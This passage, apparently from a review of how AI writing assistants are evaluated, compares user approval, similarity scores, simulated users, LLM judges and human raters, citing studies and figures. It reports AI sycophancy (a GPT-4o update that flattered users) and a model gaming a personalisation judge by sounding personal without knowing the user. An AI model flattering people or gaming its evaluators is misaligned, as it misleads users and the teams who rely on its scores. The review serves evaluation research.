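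These studies count against using approval as the only measure, but they don't justify returning to similarity scores, which can miss the same failures. Suppose an assistant changes a writer's sentence from "The benefits do not outweigh the risks" to "The risks do not outweigh the benefits". Scored against the original, the new sentence gets 100 on ROUGE-1, 83 on ROUGE-2 and 71 on ROUGE-L, although it means the opposite.

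OpenAI's automatic evaluations also failed to stop the GPT-4o update, although human expert testers had noticed something wrong. Outside judgments of quality do not settle every disagreement either. In the metaphor experiment by Lee and colleagues, the sentences that users were most satisfied with tied for the lowest marks from outside raters.

Approval can still be part of the evaluation that Ma and colleagues propose, alongside utility. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. An assistant that makes people feel disrespected has a fault even if its advice is sound, and people may stop using it, in which case its accuracy won't help them.

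### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

An evaluator who says that a user approved of help that didn't benefit them is claiming to know what would have benefited them. This claim is easiest to defend when the user has made a factual mistake. A student who accepts a fictitious reference presumably wants a real one, so an evaluator who counts the acceptance as a failure is applying the student's own standard. Tao and colleagues were more cautious about the sound suggestions and did not analyse why students accepted or rejected them, because whether such a suggestion helps can depend on the writer's goals and preferences.

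A writer may also know the facts and still disagree with the evaluator. The heavy users in the essay experiment recognised that their essays didn't sound like them, and were satisfied anyway. That may be sensible when a stranger has paid them to write the essay. It is harder to say whether the neutral essays were a loss, since a neutral essay might express the writer's considered view. Researchers could find out by asking writers for their opinion before the session and showing them afterwards where the essay departs from it. If a writer then says they have changed their mind, the neutral essay was not a loss.

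Writers can also help set the standard for quality. Rismani and colleagues based their assessment of cover letters on what participants considered good writing, such as a sincere and persuasive tone and a clear match between qualifications and job. But an applicant writes a cover letter to get an interview, so if applicant and employer disagree about what is persuasive, the applicant has good reason to want the employer's opinion.

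Sometimes the evaluator and the users have different goals. A teacher may want students to practise judging advice, even if it takes them more than twice as long, while the students want to finish. The teacher is entitled to choose an assistant that asks for reasons, but should describe the gain as learning and report the extra time separately. Combining the two into a single figure for "benefit" would hide the disagreement between teacher and students.

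Companies also face a conflict of interest, because they profit when people enjoy a product and come back to it. OpenAI accepts responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly, and it promised to let users choose between several default personalities and to explore "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT should behave. More choice helps with matters of taste, such as how warm an assistant should be, but it helps less with flattery, since a user who picks the friendliest personality may not realise that its praise means less. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when the April update came out, but the company did not yet require new models to pass a test for it.

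## Simulated users, LLM judges and outside raters

Few development teams can afford to ask writers about every new version of an assistant. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people to write documents with an AI assistant, at a cost of $6.50 per conversation. A language model playing the user cost about $0.10. A team can also rerun the model a month later with the same instructions, whereas recruiting again will bring in different people.

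Each kind of stand-in has to match the writer in a different way. A simulated user has to edit as the writer would, so a simulated Dana would have to change the draft's request for a replacement to a request for a refund. An LLM judge has to apply her priorities and mark the draft down for requesting a replacement, however polite the rest is. An outside rater may well share her values but has to see her notes to understand her situation.

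### Summaries for children and managers

When Ma and colleagues designed Revision Distance, they assumed that GPT-4 would edit as a user does. Gröner and Chiou tested a similar assumption with GPT-4o in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. In their experiments, a system summarised Wikipedia articles and an editor revised each summary for one audience, such as young children watching TV or busy managers. One version of the system received the editor's last five revisions as examples. Another kept a written list of the editor's preferences and updated it after every revision, and a third did not learn. The researchers used BERTScore and Levenshtein distance to measure how much the editor changed, because a system that learns should leave the editor less to change.

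GPT-4o first simulated the editor for 720 summaries. After one revision, both learning versions produced summaries that needed less editing than the third version's, but they didn't improve further. Thirty people then edited ten summaries each. The 13 people whose system learned from examples changed about as much at the end as at the beginning. The eight whose system kept a list changed less by the end, but Gröner and Chiou distrust this result because all eight seemed to be cutting sentences with little rewording. This version was also slow to load, which may have driven away the more conscientious participants.

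Gröner and Chiou conclude that learning gave people no benefit, which directly contradicts the simulation. Their experiment was too small to support so firm a conclusion, because with a group of 13 it could reliably detect only an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. It did not clearly reproduce the simulation's finding in people, but it also does not show that the finding was wrong.

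The evidence that GPT-4o and people edited differently is much stronger. These are the averages for the summaries they revised for children:

| Revised summaries for children | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Length (words or word-pieces) | 87.6 | 157.3 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 63.6 | 76.8 |

People often just deleted sentences, while GPT-4o rewrote the whole text in simpler language. The instructions may explain part of the difference in length, since they told only the people not to take too long over each summary. The second row partly follows from the first, because longer texts repeat more words. For managers, people and GPT-4o produced texts much closer in length.

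GPT-4o also made unnecessary edits. One summary for children already greeted them as "awesome explorers of the digital world", and GPT-4o changed this to "little adventurers of the digital playground". Gröner and Chiou reduced the problem by first asking the model whether the summary was suitable, and requesting a revision only if it answered no. Real writers tend to edit too little. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, people edited AI-written paragraphs so much less often and less heavily than expected that the researchers changed their planned analysis.

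Before editing, people also rated how well each summary suited its audience. This rating had a correlation of only 0.37 with the BERTScore between the summary and its revision, so the amount of editing is a weak indicator of how suitable people found the draft.

The human sample has a weakness too. Of 76 recruits, 64 finished. Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which they took as a sign of carelessness. The study is about how people edit, and excluding those 16 makes people look keener to edit than they were. When the researchers put those 16 back, the correlation rose to 0.49 and their conclusions about the three versions stayed the same.

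### Do newer models behave more like users?

The version of GPT-4o in these experiments dates from August 2024. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 5,000 real WildChat conversations about writing, gave each simulator the real user's goal, and had it converse with an assistant. Another model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how real and simulated users were distributed across them.

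Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical. It was 0.02 between two samples of real users, but on writing tasks it was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.48 for GPT-5.4, the two best general-purpose models. Both came closer to real users on coding tasks, at about 0.25. UserLM-8b, a small model trained on real users' messages, did best on writing (0.41), though its training data overlapped with the test. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 8 billion, so larger models were not always more realistic.

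Some of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a much newer Qwen model, which may have given them better answers and so less to complain about.

A simulator that behaves unrealistically can still show which of two assistants is better, as long as it is equally unrealistic with both. To compare assistants, it mainly needs to react to differences between them as people would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) tests one such reaction, whether users object more when an assistant challenges an opinion they have stated. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less than real users did and tended to repeat its request instead of objecting. It objected mostly when the assistant was wrong, and even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. A second GPT simulator and two Claude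 simulators came closer to real users, so one simulator's failings may not apply to others.

### Training an assistant on simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much an unrealistic simulator harms the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of a small assistant in conversation with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was an ordinary model told to role-play a user. Another was also trained on real users' messages from WildChat.

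The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each turn, participants saw responses from two assistants and chose the one they preferred. The table compares their choices with scores from LLM judges, which graded the assistants' conversations with simulated users from 0 to 100. The "unfamiliar" simulator had learned from a later set of real conversations and was not used in the training.

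| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with unfamiliar simulator | Preferred by people to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6 |
| Trained with realistic user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1 |

A team that relied on the role-playing user would have seen a gain of 20 points and no real difference between the two trained assistants. People saw no improvement in one and a modest improvement in the other. The unfamiliar simulator ranked the two correctly, so testing an assistant with a simulator that wasn't used to train it is a useful precaution. The precaution is incomplete, because even that simulator scored the assistant trained with the role-playing user 12 points higher than the original.

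More detailed instructions can also make a simulator more useful. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate the people in 459 conversations about writing documents, and compared the assistants' resulting ratings with those from the real users. The correlation was 0.55 with basic instructions and 0.70 when the simulator also received a profile of the person's background, preferences and communication style.

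The profiles came from the same people's real conversations, so a team would have to observe its users before it could simulate them this way. The correlation may also overstate the simulator's accuracy. People rated seven of the nine assistants about equally and the other two, both Phi-3 models, lower, so a simulator could achieve a fairly high correlation just by rating those two lower. Matching average ratings also doesn't mean that a simulator can predict which assistant will suit a particular writer. Among 186 pairs of people who had worked on the same topic with the same assistant, 42% gave it ratings more than one point apart on a ten-point scale.

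### A top mark for the wrong answer

An LLM judge assesses text without anyone using it. In WRAVAL, the judge grades four qualities of each rewrite, but only the human graders' 0-to-3 scale covers how much work the rewrite still needs. Benedict and colleagues report high agreement between the judge and people but give no figure. A figure corrected for chance would help, because high raw agreement can be weak evidence, as it was in Fang and colleagues' simulated acceptance test.

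Benedict and colleagues describe one clear disagreement. A small model had to make the sentence "Could you please turn on the fan?" more casual, but it promised to turn on the fan instead. The judge gave this reply the top mark of 3, although it would have earned 0 on the human scale, for "not a rewrite". WRAVAL has a separate check because of replies like this.

They also found that some judges were much stricter than others under the same instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took marks off for the spacing around emojis and treated replacing "good morning" with "Hey" as a fault. The older Claude 3 Sonnet was more lenient and closer to the standards of Amazon's product and quality teams. A more capable judge may therefore be a worse match for the people it replaces. Those teams were also standing in for Amazon's customers, whose standards might differ from theirs.

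### Judging matters of taste

LLM judges have more trouble when neither text contains an obvious mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a test with 1,800 pairs of creative texts, screened for errors and matched for length. On average, 14 language models agreed with trained annotators on which text was better in 53.9% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. A model trained specifically to reason about preferences reached 81.8% on the English pairs, so the low average doesn't mean that the annotators' ratings were arbitrary.

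*JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests that such disagreements can arise from giving the same qualities different weight. When 19 LLM judges compared two answers about home workouts, all 19 rated answer B more specific, and all 18 whose verdict didn't depend on the order of the answers rated A more insightful. Yet they split 8 to 11 on which was better overall. A developer who picks one of these judges also picks its weighting, which may not match a particular writer's.

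One remedy is to tell the judge what the user wants. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge with a separate list of criteria for each user agreed with human raters on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. But these pairs were easy to judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the better responses an average of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12. Drafts from two competing assistants will usually be much closer in quality.

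A judge can also give a high personalisation score to writing that only sounds personal. *APM* (2026) told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The judge's score for personalisation rose by 369%. To prevent this, *APM* scores each feature of style separately and makes users equally likely to want that feature or its opposite. An assistant that ignores the user then gets an average score, however warmly it writes.

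Formatting can have a similar effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five LLM judges almost always preferred the version of a response with headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people who read the same 30 pairs did not share this strong preference, though one of them was an author of the study. A bias like this could easily reward the wrong draft when the assistant is writing emails.

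Averaging several judges' scores removes such a bias only if the judges don't share it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that on some criteria every LLM judge's scores differed from the human grades in the same direction. One possible reason is that the human raters knew something that wasn't in the text, such as what other learners' essays are usually like.

### What outside raters miss

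Human raters can lack information too, and may not check the information they have. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had one group of online workers rate the overall quality of summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. Another group marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, by almost a full point. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to find.

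The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 texts for each type of error themselves. The workers overlooked many factual errors and misrepresentations, especially in assertive texts. They underestimated the share of texts with such errors by 17 to 22 percentage points for assertive writing and by 5 to 8 points for cautious writing. The models are now old, but readers probably trust a confident tone about as much as they did in 2023.

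These workers at least had the source material. Someone rating Dana's email without her notes would have to judge it on tone and grammar. It's easy to give raters the notes, but they still won't know how annoyed she wants to sound.

Hiring more raters makes an average more precise, but it doesn't make the raters agree. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when raters of creative writing agree barely more than chance, the majority vote depends on who happened to take part. It recommends reporting the range of preferences instead of a single winner.

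### Checking a stand-in

A team can justify using a stand-in for real users once it has compared the two on the same task, but only for the decision that the comparison covered. If the team wants to choose between two assistants, it should check that the stand-in and a sample of writers prefer the same one by a similar margin. Similar average ratings are not enough, because a stand-in can match the writers' average and still miss what changed between versions.

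A stand-in doesn't have to match people's choices perfectly, because people don't always repeat their own choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A stand-in can agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. For example, someone who picks draft A 80% of the time will repeat their own earlier choice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks A will agree with them 80% of the time.

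Checking an LLM judge against human ratings can also show how to improve it. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was too generous when judging advice on interface design. Adding one sentence telling it to be conservative raised its agreement with people from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, compared with 0.72 between human experts. Newer models may well narrow the gap further, but a team needs human ratings to find out whether they have.

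The same stand-in can be good enough for one decision and not for another. In the CoWriter experiment, Amar and colleagues used a language model to classify the students' messages, and two PhD students labelled 118 of them for comparison. Agreement (kappa) was 0.62 for the type of writing activity but 0.46 for how engaged the student seemed, so the model's activity counts are more trustworthy than its engagement measure. Neither figure measures whether the model can tell which blog post is better.

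*TellOnce* (2026) reports a similar contrast in programming. A simulated user was good at predicting when five AI researchers would correct a coding assistant, and it stayed silent in 94% of the cases where they had made no correction. It was worse at identifying the exact preference behind a correction. A similar simulator for writing could help a team estimate how often users will correct an assistant, but the team would still have to ask users what they wanted changed.

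Simulations need less checking when a wrong result would do little harm. Gröner and Chiou used theirs to plan the human experiment, and halved the number of summaries per person after seeing how early the simulated results levelled off. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) similarly proposes using simulated workload ratings to refine designs before people test them. If the simulation is wrong, the test with people can still reveal it, unless the team has already discarded the version that writers would have preferred.
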